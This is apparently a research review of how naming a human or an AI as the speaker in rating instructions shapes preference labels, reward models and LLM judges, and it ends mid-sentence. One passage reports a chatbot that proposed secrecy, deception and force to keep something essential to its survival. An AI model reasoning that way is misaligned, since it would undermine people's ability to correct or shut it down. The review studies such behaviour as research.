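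The features explain some datasets much better than others. Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies. The features predicted those votes almost as well as a reward model did (0.700 against 0.716, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They did far worse on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (0.587 against 0.789), so the features miss much of what influenced those raters.

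A dataset can show what raters prefer only in qualities that differ between the replies. PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM collected replies from 21 models, and the replies differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model for four replies with diverse values, so its replies differed mostly in content. If no model in a dataset claims to have a brother, the labels can't show how raters would have reacted to that claim.

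*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) recovers written rules instead of numerical features. A language model takes pairs of responses with the raters' choices and generates principles that might explain those choices, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers keep one principle from each group of similar ones, test how well each predicts the choices, and retain the best predictors. To check the method, they reversed every choice in a set of human judgments. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs with the recovered rules, compared with 27% without them.

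The rules clearly captured something about the choices, but more than one set of rules can fit the same data. Neither the labels nor the recovered rules show whom raters were imagining. By default, the method also discards any rule relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, which would probably exclude a rule about invented relatives.

### Jokes on Reddit

Reddit votes can help show the standards people apply to human speakers, since people write the comments and other people vote on them. Movva and colleagues used pairs of comments in which the winner had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. Informal language or slang raised a comment's win rate by 7 percentage points, and answering with a joke instead of detailed guidance raised it by 3.

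Raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM, who were judging AI replies, tended to reject jokes and informality. On its own, this contrast would fit the idea that people enjoy jokes from other people but want a machine to just answer.

The Arena results make that explanation much less convincing. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each one. Arena's visitors liked flippant jokes, as Reddit's readers did, and strongly favoured an informal tone, even though AI models had written every reply. They may have imagined human speakers, but a simpler explanation is that people who visit a website to try out chatbots are in the mood for jokes. PRISM's creators encouraged participants to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to seem out of place.

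*Feedback Forensics* (2025) also reports that most personality traits had a similar effect on choices in three datasets of AI replies, Arena, PRISM and MultiPref, but Arena's visitors didn't appear to favour politeness as the other raters did. Groups of raters can evidently differ in this way even when they are all judging AI.

Reddit also has its own customs, and voters may reward a comment for entertaining everyone who reads the thread. Votes from a more formal site such as Stack Exchange, where people also answer each other's questions, could help separate these customs from standards for human speakers. If voters there reject jokes, the preference for jokes is probably specific to Reddit.

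The findings on personal stories, which matter more for the camping anecdote, are inconsistent even within Reddit. Comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance won 10 points more often, but comments that gave general advice without anecdotes also won 7 points more often. The two features probably describe different kinds of comment, and neither isolates the effect of a personal story.

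### Replies that mention being an AI

Some of the features concern statements like "I'm an AI", which opens reply B in the hiking pair. In PRISM, replies that didn't mention being an AI won 8 points more often. On Arena, replies describing the speaker as an AI without personal experiences or opinions won 3 points less often.

These results may reflect a dislike of refusals more than a preference for a speaker who sounds human, because a model often says "As an AI" just before it declines to answer. In PRISM, refusing to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic lowered a reply's win rate by 14 points, while sharing personal experiences or opinions in the first person raised the win rate by only 2 points. Reply B admits to being an AI but still asks the hiker a friendly question, so its chances may be better than we would expect from these figures.

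### Human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human a text sounds without looking for particular phrases. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely the text would be after "he said" or "she said", and how likely it would be after "it said":

HumT = log [P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said")]

A greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero, and computer code scores below it. Students who judged a sample of texts largely agreed about which ones seemed human-like, and their judgments matched the scores reasonably well.

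In all five preference datasets the researchers examined, the preferred replies scored as less human-like on average than the rejected replies to the same prompts. The differences were small, and the largest, in PRISM, was about 4%.

One of their examples from Arena resembles the hiking pair. A user asked "how old are you?", and the reply "i am 30 years old" lost to "I am an AI and do not have a physical form". The user apparently preferred an honest answer from an AI to a made-up human one, but this is a single pair that the researchers chose as an illustration.

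One of the five datasets consists of Reddit votes, and readers there also preferred the less human-like comments, even though people had written all of them. An objection to machines posing as people can't explain that preference, so the results don't establish that raters were applying standards meant for a machine. HumT scores tend to be lower for longer and more analytical texts, and the comparison doesn't hold length constant, so readers may just have preferred comments with more substance.

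In PRISM, raters preferred less human-like replies, which at face value suggests that they pictured a machine. They also disliked replies that used the phrase "As an AI", which suggests that they pictured a person. A preference for informative answers would explain both patterns without assuming that raters imagined any speaker, since stock greetings and refusals tend to contain little information.

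The raters' backgrounds don't seem to explain the preference for a less human-like tone. In PRISM, Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences in this preference by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. Topic may matter more. Preferred replies to greetings were slightly more human-like than rejected ones, though this difference was not statistically significant.

In a further study, the researchers showed Americans replies from an ordinary model and from a version they had trained to sound less human. The instructions described both replies as coming from "an AI chat model". The less human-like version won on 40% of prompts and the ordinary one on 36%, a gap that could be due to chance.

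The raters' comments are more informative than the totals. One rater objected to a sympathetic apology because AIs "do not feel things". Another chose the ordinary model's reply because it was "More human and friendly". Both knew that an AI had written the replies, but they disagreed about whether it should sound like one.

### What reward models pick up

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared two open-source reward models, only one of which was trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the conversations for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reward model's score when the others were held constant. Harmlessness raised scores by 2.09 points in the model trained on HH-RLHF but lowered them by 0.85 in the other. The model trained on HH-RLHF also gave lower scores to conversations that GPT-4 Turbo had labeled anthropomorphic.

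This is what Anthropic's instructions should have produced, since they told raters to reject replies like the one about the assistant's son Cody. But the anthropomorphic category is broad. In the longer version of the paper, *SEAL* (2024), the labelling prompt covers both an assistant that says it is human and one that seems to have consciousness or feelings. Anthropic's instructions forbade the first but allowed some empathy. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF replies that avoided emotions or moral judgments won 5 points less often, so raters may have objected to claims of being human but tolerated some warmth.

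Replies in which a model claims to be human may also score lower because they are worse in ways that the other 18 features don't capture.

A reward model also doesn't reproduce its training labels exactly. In 26% of pairs, the one trained on HH-RLHF gave the higher score to the reply that raters had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo's choices often differed from the raters' on these pairs too, which suggests that some of the labels were mistakes or close calls.

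Movva and colleagues tested the link between labels and reward models more directly. Arena's visitors often voted against replies that refused harmful requests. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained reward models on the original and altered data. With the original labels, the reward model scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. With 1,000 labels reversed, it scored 46.2%, and its performance on other tests hardly changed.

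The replies were identical in both versions, so the labels must have caused the improvement. If naming an AI as the speaker reversed as many labels on personal anecdotes, the reward model's scores for anecdotes should change too. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because invented anecdotes may be rare and some raters would keep their original choice.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model trained directly on comparisons. They trained a copy of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs. The trained copy sounded less human than the original, probably because the preferred replies also sounded less human. Training a second copy on the same pairs with the choices shuffled would have helped test this explanation, since further training may change a model's tone whichever replies raters prefer.

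### Why a finished chatbot reveals less

It is much harder to infer what raters imagined from the way a finished chatbot talks. Its developers may have trained it on sample replies before they collected any preference labels, and the people who write those samples bring their own ideas about the speaker. Blender's claim to have an older sister, for example, could easily have come from the human conversations in its training data. A model can also learn invented biographies and phrases such as "As an AI" from internet text during pretraining. Developers can also use a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell it to identify itself as an AI regardless of what raters preferred.

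Whether training seems to have made chatbots more or less human-like depends on what researchers compare them with. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbot replies sounded more human than general web text and suggested that later training was responsible. But web text contains many articles and product pages, while chatbots usually answer somebody. When the researchers compared people's and models' answers to the same prompts, the models' answers sounded less human.

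The experiment with Llama 3 avoids much of this problem because both versions had the same pretraining and the same sample replies. The remaining difference came from training on preference pairs.

### The link that remains untested

Kern and colleagues randomised the layout of a labelling task, and Movva and colleagues altered the labels after people had supplied them. Neither they nor Findeis, Revel, Cheng and their colleagues randomly assigned raters to judge the same replies as coming from different speakers, trained a reward model on each group's labels, and compared the results.

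The claim that naming a different speaker would change enough labels to alter a reward model is therefore still an inference. It is fairly safe for responses in which the speaker claims to have siblings or a childhood, provided the dataset contains enough of them, because Gros and colleagues found a large gap between what people accept from a human and from a machine. It is much less certain for jokes, sympathy and opinions, where the effect of the speaker is smaller or unknown and the existing datasets show mixed results.

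## Does the problem remain when a language model does the rating?

The problem remains, though it becomes easier to study. A language model that rates replies works from a written prompt, so developers know what they told it about the speaker. If the prompt doesn't mention the speaker, the rating depends on associations from the model's training, which are much harder to inspect. A few words about the source of a text can change a model's rating drastically. But calling the source "an LLM" (a large language model) instead of "a person" made very little difference in the largest test, which used statements about policy.

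### From a principle to a label

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic replaced people's judgments of harmlessness with AI feedback. They call their list of written principles a constitution. Each label takes three steps:

1. A chatbot produces two replies to a prompt designed to provoke harmful output.
2. The researchers give a second model, the feedback model, a multiple-choice question. It contains the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the replies marked A and B.
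3. They read off the probability that the feedback model assigns to each letter and rescale the two so that they add up to 1. A label can therefore be 0.63 for A, where a person would simply have chosen A.

The researchers then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 in which people had chosen the more helpful reply. So the method still used human raters. A friendly question about mountains would have belonged with the helpfulness data, where people chose the better reply.

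### Who speaks in the constitution?

The 16 principles describe the speaker in different ways.

| Speaker in the principle | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant | 11 | "Which of these assistant responses exhibits less harmful and more acceptable behavior?" |
| An assistant, compared with a person | 1 | What "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say |
| A person | 1 | What someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say |
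| Nobody in particular | 3 | The response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" |

None of them contains the word "AI", but the question around them introduces "a conversation between a human and an assistant", which implies that the assistant isn't human. That is a stronger hint than InstructGPT's raters got from "customer assistant".

If every principle had an equal chance of selection, about 22,900 labels came from the two that appeal to a person. This probably did little harm, because a wise person and a well-behaved program should refuse most of the same requests. Even for the hiking pair, two principles out of 16 wouldn't be enough to make the camping story score higher than the honest reply. Suppose the feedback model favours the story with probability 81.8% under those two and 18.2% under the other 14, as the two groups of raters did in the earlier example. The average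 is 26%, and the reward model would score the story 1.04 lower than the honest reply. The feedback model's interpretation of "assistant" matters far more here than the mention of Gandhi, because most of the labels would favour the story if the model took the word to mean a person in a service job.

Human roles also appear earlier, when a model criticises and rewrites its own replies. In one instruction, the standard for a reply is what a "caring, sensitive friend or therapist would say".

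The finished chatbot sometimes did talk like a person. When asked about plastic straws, it began "Personally, I think" and suggested that "we" could often skip the straw. It's hard to attribute this to the principles, because an older Anthropic model trained only on human labels also gave its opinion about what "we" should do. And when a user asked whether any experiences had made it hate people, the newer chatbot talked about the user's feelings and didn't invent any experiences.

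### Principles written for an AI

The prompts in Anthropic's next study, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), described each conversation as one between a human and "an AI assistant". The study also included principles against an AI expressing a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, a taste for risk, or insistence on its own identity. One principle favours responses that "avoid implying that AI systems have or care about personal identity". These are speaker norms in a strict sense, since nobody would object to a person who said they wanted to stay alive.

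Their opening example shows why a team might want such rules. A user asked what the chatbot would do if people might take away something essential for its survival. A model trained on human helpfulness labels proposed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. Kundu and colleagues say they are studying what models say, without assuming that models want anything. The answer would be reasonable for a character in a survival story, and a rater who read the question that way might well have rewarded it.

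The researchers then compared two sets of principles, keeping the questions, the pairs of replies and the feedback model the same. They trained one reward model on labels from the specific principles and another on labels from nine general principles about what is good for humanity. The general principles worked nearly as well on some traits, but on self-identity the reward model trained on them favoured the reply that insisted less on an identity only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that an AI's claims about its identity are only loosely connected to the good of humanity.

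This is good evidence that the wording of a labelling prompt affects the resulting reward model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of naming the speaker, because both sets of labels came from prompts that mentioned an AI assistant, and the principles differed in much more than whom they described.

An advantage of written principles is that outsiders can find problems in them. For example, two of the four principles on self-identity seem to conflict, since one favours "greater belief in the continuity of identity" and the other favours replies that avoid implying a persistent identity. If two human raters held these views instead, the conflict could go unnoticed.

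Kundu and colleagues also trained chatbots with the general principles, and these mostly declined to give opinions. When asked whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants into our country", one replied that it would not express a view "as an AI system". A version trained without any human helpfulness labels became evasive after about 250 training steps. The comparison chatbots stated more preferences, but they were trained on different questions as well as different principles, so the principles may not explain the whole difference.

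### Prompts for judging finished chatbots

Developers also use language models as judges to compare finished chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) contains a widely known prompt for this. Under that prompt, the judge evaluates responses "provided by two AI assistants", considering their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The author is clearly a machine, but none of these factors concerns how a machine should describe itself. The camping story should lose on accuracy and might gain on creativity, and the prompt has no rule for weighing the two.

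*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* has GPT-4 rate each quality with a separate prompt about a "chatbot response". The factuality prompt asks GPT-4 to count inaccuracies, so an invented brother in the story should count as one. The helpfulness prompt described earlier, with its critical user, is less clear about whether to penalize the invention. The researchers also compared GPT-4 with human raters on whether 100 answers contained any factual error, and the two agreed 61% of the time. When the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. But the answers explained science, history and everyday life, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 would catch a false claim about the speaker.

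Putting a rule in a prompt doesn't guarantee that it works. The MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction to avoid any bias from the order of the answers, yet the paper shows a case in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, told models that the order and labels of the options were random, but the biases remained. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle. An instruction such as "judge this as an AI's reply" could fail in either a prompt or a constitution.

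### Changing the stated source

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) is the largest experiment on source labels. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics such as lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 100% under ten conditions. The prompt either gave no source or attributed the statement to a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an LLM, or one of the four models by name. Because the text stayed the same, differences between conditions in the 192,000 ratings come from the stated source.

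| Model doing the rating | Change when the source is "an LLM" | Change when the source is "a person from China" (international politics only) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
| Mistral | −0.85 | −4.51 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

The changes are in percentage points relative to ratings where the prompt gave no source. Attribution to "a person" also moved the ratings slightly, and the gap between ratings under the person and LLM attributions was under one point for every model.

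The individual cases reveal more than the averages. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a call for universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models infer what the named source is supposed to think and rate the statement against that.

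This looks a lot like applying an imagined speaker's norms, and applying them badly, since many Americans want public healthcare. It also suggests why the label "an LLM" had so little effect. A model can infer almost nothing from that label about the speaker's view of lockdowns. It should be able to infer much more about whether the speaker has a brother, but the statements contained arguments about public issues and no personal histories. The small gap is therefore poor evidence that a judge would treat the hiking replies the same way regardless of who was speaking.

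The ratings have other limits. Most average ratings were already above 90% when no source was given, so a label had little room to raise them. Models may agree too readily with whatever statement they are shown. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) set out to separate this bias from models' other biases. Having a model choose between two replies avoids some of this bias, because it can't agree with both. All four models are now well behind the best ones, so these effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

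### Changing who actually wrote the text

Even when no source is stated, a judge could respond to a text's actual authorship through its style alone. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by offering models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, without saying who wrote either. The final experiment covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models wrote the model descriptions, and the same five chose between the descriptions in each pair, which were shown in both orders. The prompts asked which product or paper to choose, not which text was better.

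The models strongly favoured products that a model had described. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that each model chose the product with GPT-4's description between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The human figures are rough because they came from a small number of research assistants in the preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), who could also say that they had no preference. Those assistants chose GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers 60% of the time, so for papers the models may have picked the better text.

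Żatuchin also asked whether each model favoured its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than its general leanings and the text's general appeal would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). So the models seem to prefer machine prose in general, and any extra preference for their own is small. In the 27 runs that recorded order, the order of the descriptions decided the choice for a median of 40% of items.

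Labels and style therefore had opposite effects, at least in these two experiments. Three of Germani and Spitale's four models gave slightly lower ratings to text labelled as an LLM's, while Laurito and colleagues' models preferred text that an LLM had really written. People show a similar split when they rate sympathetic messages. Changing "assistant" to "AI assistant" in a prompt changes the label but doesn't remove the judge's preference for a certain style.

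That preference matters less when a model wrote both replies, as in most preference data, but the judge could still favour whichever reply sounds more like ordinary chatbot output. Żatuchin's review mentions a finding that judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable, whoever wrote it. A judge might then pick "I'm an AI, so I've never been up one" because it has seen thousands of similar sentences. The developer would get an honest chatbot, but the judge would have rewarded familiar wording rather than honesty. With a different pair of replies, the same bias could lead the judge to pick a stock apology.

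### Keeping the instruction with the score

In both Anthropic studies, the reward model is trained on the labels without the principles used to produce them, so it cannot distinguish a label based on what Gandhi might say from one based on what an assistant should say. This is the same hidden context problem, except that the developers have a record of the missing context.

*FairJudge* (2026) lists several judges that take a rubric, or written scoring guide, as part of their input, including Prometheus, Auto-J and the multilingual M-Prometheus. A developer who used such a judge to supply the reward during training could state in the rubric that the speaker is an AI with no family and no past. The judge would then have a rule to apply whenever it scored a reply like the camping story. If the rubric only identified the speaker as an AI, the judge would have no more guidance on sympathy and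 opinions than Anthropic's and DeepMind's human raters had. The developer also cannot assume that the judge will follow the rubric, because the context-aware reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained did poorly when instructed to prefer worse replies.

### What gets easier, and what doesn't

Bai and colleagues wanted AI feedback partly because it lets developers change the objective without collecting new human labels. This also makes it easy to test how the imagined speaker affects ratings. A team could run the same pairs of replies through three prompts that differ only in whether they mention "a human assistant", "an AI assistant" or "an assistant". Suppose the judge gives the camping story a probability of 0.80 with the first wording, 0.20 with the second and 0.35 with the third. By the same calculation as for human raters, the judge puts 25% of its weight on the human speaker when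 the prompt says only "an assistant". Each comparison can start from a fresh prompt, so the judge won't carry over a standard from the previous item as a person might. The judge can also write out its reasons, as DeepSeek Reasoner did about Taiwan, though these may not be what produced the rating.

None of the studies above ran that test, and its result would show how the judge rates responses, not what people want from a machine. A judge that marks down all sympathy from an AI may have learned to do so from science fiction, company policies or other chatbots.

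The feedback model has to supply the meaning of "good for humanity" in general principles. Kundu and colleagues expect that meaning to depend on culture, language, era and the mix of text in the training data, and they call this a potentially huge problem for their approach. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that any resulting bias is difficult to detect before developers release the system. "AI assistant" is a narrower phrase, but a model also has to learn its implications from somewhere.

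Part of what the feedback model learned may come from human raters. When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason in writing before choosing, they used one already trained on people's helpfulness labels. If those people had pictured a friendly human as the speaker, their preference could have reached the new labels through the feedback model, with no person involved at that stage.

When human raters picture different speakers, their labels conflict, and someone may ask why. Using a single model as the judge also removes this warning sign, because the model may apply the same mistaken reading to all 182,831 comparisons and appear consistent. Adding judges from other companies would help only if they had learned different habits, and the shared taste that Żatuchin describes suggests that they may often make the same mistakes.

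## Which speaker should the instructions name, and how can a team check what raters imagined?

A team building a general-purpose chatbot should usually tell raters that the speaker is an AI, describe what it can do, and ask them to expect help as good as a competent human's. The best wording depends on what the team wants the labels for. Raters may not follow the instructions, so the team should test the wording by randomly assigning raters to different versions and having everyone judge the same pairs of replies. Detecting a small effect takes several hundred raters.

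### The case for a competent human

Raters have judged what other people say all their lives, so they know what good advice from a pharmacist sounds like, but many have no settled idea of good advice from an AI. Raters can also hold a human speaker to a higher standard, since the few people in the "Robot R" survey who mentioned formulaic wording minded it less from a machine than from a person.

*Appropriateness is all you need!* (2023) argues that safety is too narrow a standard for what chatbots may say. It proposes appropriateness instead, modelled on how people approach what others say in conversation. This standard allows a range of acceptable replies and accommodates the customs of different communities.

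However, what is appropriate between people depends on who is talking. "I've always believed in you" is kind from a parent but odd from a stranger. Applying the standard consistently therefore means asking what is appropriate from an AI. The camping story fails that standard because it invents a brother, which would be inappropriate from a person too.

A human standard also assumes a speaker who can answer for what they say. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses Butlin and Viebahn's argument that an agent can make assertions only if the people it talks to can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, which meets one condition for sanction, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that even advanced chatbots fail another. Raters don't need to settle that dispute, but they do need to know whether anyone is accountable for a line such as "You have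 my word."

### Different sentences need different standards

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that no single test of truth or accuracy fits everything a chatbot says. They use a standard philosophical division of utterances into five kinds, each with its own test. The last column of the table applies their scheme to rating.

| Kind of utterance | Example | What makes it succeed | Does the speaker matter? |
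|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | "It's raining in London." | It is true | Mainly when the claim is about the speaker |
| Directive | "See a doctor this week." | It serves a goal the listener has reason to pursue | Usually not much |
| Expressive | "I'm so sorry." | The speaker has the feeling | Yes |
| Commissive | "I'll remind you on Friday." | The speaker keeps the commitment | Yes |
| Performative | "Your refund is approved." | The speaker has the authority to make it so | Yes |

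Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of an AI expressing feelings, making promises or issuing official decisions. A competent human is therefore a good model for most facts and advice, but a poor one for these three. This supports the approach in Anthropic's 2022 instructions, which asked for the helpfulness of a friend or expert without a made-up personal life.

The promise example also shows that "an AI" can be too vague a description of the speaker. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to promises from systems that lack the memory or the means to keep them. A chatbot connected to the user's calendar may be able to set a reminder for Friday, but one without that connection can't. Raters can judge the promise only if the instructions specify which kind of system is speaking.

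The type of conversation matters too. In scientific discussion, the speaker should keep established facts apart from opinion, though a school textbook can simplify in ways a research paper can't. In public debate, people should report their own beliefs honestly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want AI systems to respect the norms of democratic debate, such as civility, but not to take on the role of citizens, since they aren't citizens and have no right to free speech. In storytelling, literal truth matters far less, and an AI can express feelings or make promises as part of a role. If the hiker had asked the chatbot to play an old climbing partner, the camping story could be the better reply.

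Real conversations often mix these types, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their own account of the norms impressionistic. They base it on English, and they argue for how chatbots should talk without showing what users want. But their argument is a good reason to tell raters that a role the user assigns takes priority over the default speaker.

### The case for asking what designers should do

A team could also ask raters, "Which reply should we train our AI to give?" This matches the third of Chen and Xie's targets, how a designer should program an AI. The question describes the purpose of a label accurately, because developers use the rater's choice to shape many future replies.

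A designer can also consider things that don't appear in the reply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think "I'm sorry to hear that" may be justified from a therapy chatbot if it improves the patient's well-being and the overall interaction is transparent. A designer can study patients' progress and decide what the app tells them at the start, but a rater who sees two short replies can't do either.

Putting the question to raters has the same problem, because they would have to predict effects they can't observe. The question also mentions training, and people in the ultimatum game behaved differently when they believed they were training an AI. The question is better suited to a few general decisions, such as whether the chatbot should ever take sides in an election, than to thousands of pairs.

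### What is the rater's judgment for?

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and each calls for a different instruction. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' views to new cases. Under the evidence model, they supply information about a fact or about a community's views. Under the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public.

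| Model | Possible question about the hiking replies | Who should answer | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which reply better fits our description of the assistant?" | People who can reproduce the designers' choices | As error, checked against the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | "Is what this reply says about the chatbot true?" | People who know the system | As a sign that someone is mistaken |
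| Evidence about preferences | "Which reply would most users want from an AI chatbot?" | A representative group, or people who know users well | As a result to preserve, for example as a percentage |
| Authority | "Should our AI chatbot be allowed to talk about itself this way?" | A randomly chosen, representative group | By a fair voting rule |

Under the extension model, the instructions should describe the speaker in detail, including how warm it is and whether it has opinions, because raters aren't supposed to choose these traits. A team that wants evidence about preferences should name the AI as the speaker, so that all raters answer the same question, but shouldn't tell them how an AI ought to talk. Under the authority model, raters can decide how the speaker may present itself, but not whether it is a machine.

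Mixing the models can mislead the public. Suppose a company tells raters that an AI should have no opinions, then announces that people prefer chatbots without opinions. The raters were extending the company's view, but the company presents their labels as evidence of the public's view. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can make a company seem less responsible for its own decisions.

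Coyne recommends dividing the judgment into separate qualities and using the model that suits each one. The evidence model suits factual accuracy, the authority model suits political controversy, and the extension model suits most questions of style. For the hiking pair, raters could answer one question about whether the claim about a brother is true and another about which reply has the better tone. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a pleasant tone when the claim is false, and Coyne leaves open how to settle such conflicts.

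The recommendation on style is less convincing for warmth. Coyne argues that designers have no moral need to consult others about whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since it is their product. But users have a stake in whether a chatbot says "I care about you", because the phrase also suggests a state of mind and could lead them to misunderstand what they are talking to.

*Cultural Compass* (2026) instead gives language-model judges prompts that separate the norms a user should follow with other people from the norms the AI should follow when addressing the user. If someone asks what to say at a funeral, the suggested condolence should suit a human mourner, while the chatbot's introduction to it should suit an AI. Raters told to imagine only one speaker would judge part of that reply by the wrong standard.

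### Does naming an AI bring in stereotypes?

The words "an AI" will make some raters think of a cold robot from a film and others of the chatbot they used that morning. No wording is completely neutral. In Chen and Xie's experiment, people were less likely to approve of a robot's action when they were also told that engineers had programmed it. Leaving the speaker out doesn't solve the problem, because raters can bring the same stereotypes to a machine they imagine unprompted, and the team won't know which raters imagined a machine.

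Some stereotypes are factual mistakes. A rater who believes chatbots can't process images will mark down "There's a crack near the handle in your photo" even when it's true. A sentence about the system's abilities can correct this. Other stereotypes concern how machines ought to behave, such as the view that they should never offer sympathy. If the designers disagree with that view, a team using the extension model can correct it with worked examples. A team collecting evidence about preferences should not try to change it, because it is part of what they want to measure.

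A workable instruction for an ordinary chatbot might be: "Both replies come from an AI chatbot. It can search the web, but it has no body, family or life outside its conversations. Choose the reply that helps the user more, and reject false claims about the chatbot itself. If the user asked it to play a character, judge it as that character." This lets raters decide how to judge expressions of sympathy and opinion. A longer description would settle more cases but also influence raters more. To measure the effect of the extra detail, the team could give half of the raters only the first sentence and the request to choose the more helpful reply.

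### A test with three instructions

The basic test randomly assigns raters to three groups, which researchers call arms. Everyone reads that both replies come from an AI chatbot and that their choices will help train one. The groups then get different questions:

- "Which reply is better for an AI chatbot to give?"
- "Which reply would be better if a knowledgeable person were giving it?"
- "Which reply is better?"

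The shared introduction keeps beliefs about authorship and purpose the same, so those beliefs can't explain a difference between the arms. But it also gives the third group a hint that the team's usual instructions may lack. If the team wants to know what raters imagine in everyday work, it should add a fourth arm with the usual instructions unchanged.

Each rater should see only one version of the instructions, so that nobody exaggerates the contrast between versions or applies the standard from one to another. All groups of raters should judge the same pairs, with the left and right positions shuffled.

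The pairs should include personal claims, sympathy, opinions and promises, because the speaker probably matters more for some of these than for others. They should also include controls where the speaker shouldn't matter, such as two pieces of working code, one easier to read than the other. The controls need to be fairly close calls, because if 99% of raters choose the same code in one arm, there is little room for a change to show. A shift on the controls would suggest that the wording had changed something besides the imagined speaker, perhaps how carefully people read.

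These three questions differ from the wording tests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Those tests use versions with the same meaning, so a large difference in answers reveals an unstable preference. A question about a person and a question about an AI mean different things, so a rater with firm views could answer them differently.

Raters also change their minds for no obvious reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Random assignment keeps this noise from favouring one group, but the noise still makes the measured effect smaller. If every rater had a fixed preference and chose against it at random 20% of the time, repeated choices would match 68% of the time, and a 10-point shift in real preferences would appear as 6 points in the labels. Real errors are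 surely less uniform, but repeating a few pairs would show a team roughly how noisy its own raters are.

### Asking raters whom they pictured

Once raters have finished, the team should ask, "Who or what, if anyone, did you picture giving these replies?" Asking earlier could put a speaker into their heads. Raters should answer first in their own words, then choose from a list that includes a person, an AI, different speakers at different times, and "not sure". Someone could picture a program for code and a friend for small talk, so showing raters a pair of replies they have already judged may help them remember.

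In the arms that name a speaker, the answers show whether raters followed the instruction. If only 60% of raters in the AI arm report picturing an AI, the difference between the arms probably understates the effect the imagined speaker can have. In the unnamed arm, the answers give a rough estimate of how many raters imagined a human, which the team can compare with the estimate from the choices themselves. Neither is fully reliable, and raters who pictured no one may work out a sensible answer afterwards.

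Interviews can catch some of what a questionnaire misses. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, as part of the most thorough of their three levels of checking. *Flawed but Memorable* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, used in a study where students judged explanations of computer code. Participants practised thinking aloud, then talked through each explanation as they marked it up. The interviewer stayed silent apart from neutral prompts such as "keep talking".

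An interviewer studying which speaker raters imagine should likewise avoid mentioning a speaker. Raters may reveal the speaker they imagine without being asked, for example by saying "he sounds friendly" or "it shouldn't pretend to know that".

But thinking aloud may alter the judgments. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) avoided the method, citing cognitive psychology research that it worsens performance by drawing people's attention to features that are easy to describe but often uninformative. A rater might notice "my brother" and start thinking about the speaker only because they have to keep talking. The team should therefore interview a separate group and keep their choices out of the main comparison.

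### How many judgments does the test need?

Suppose raters choose the more personal reply 50% of the time in one arm and 55% in another. Two settings determine how much data the team needs to detect this shift. The significance level, usually 5%, is how often the test would report a difference if the instructions had no effect. Power is how often it would detect a real shift of the stated size, and researchers often aim for 80%. For two arms of equal size, a standard approximation is

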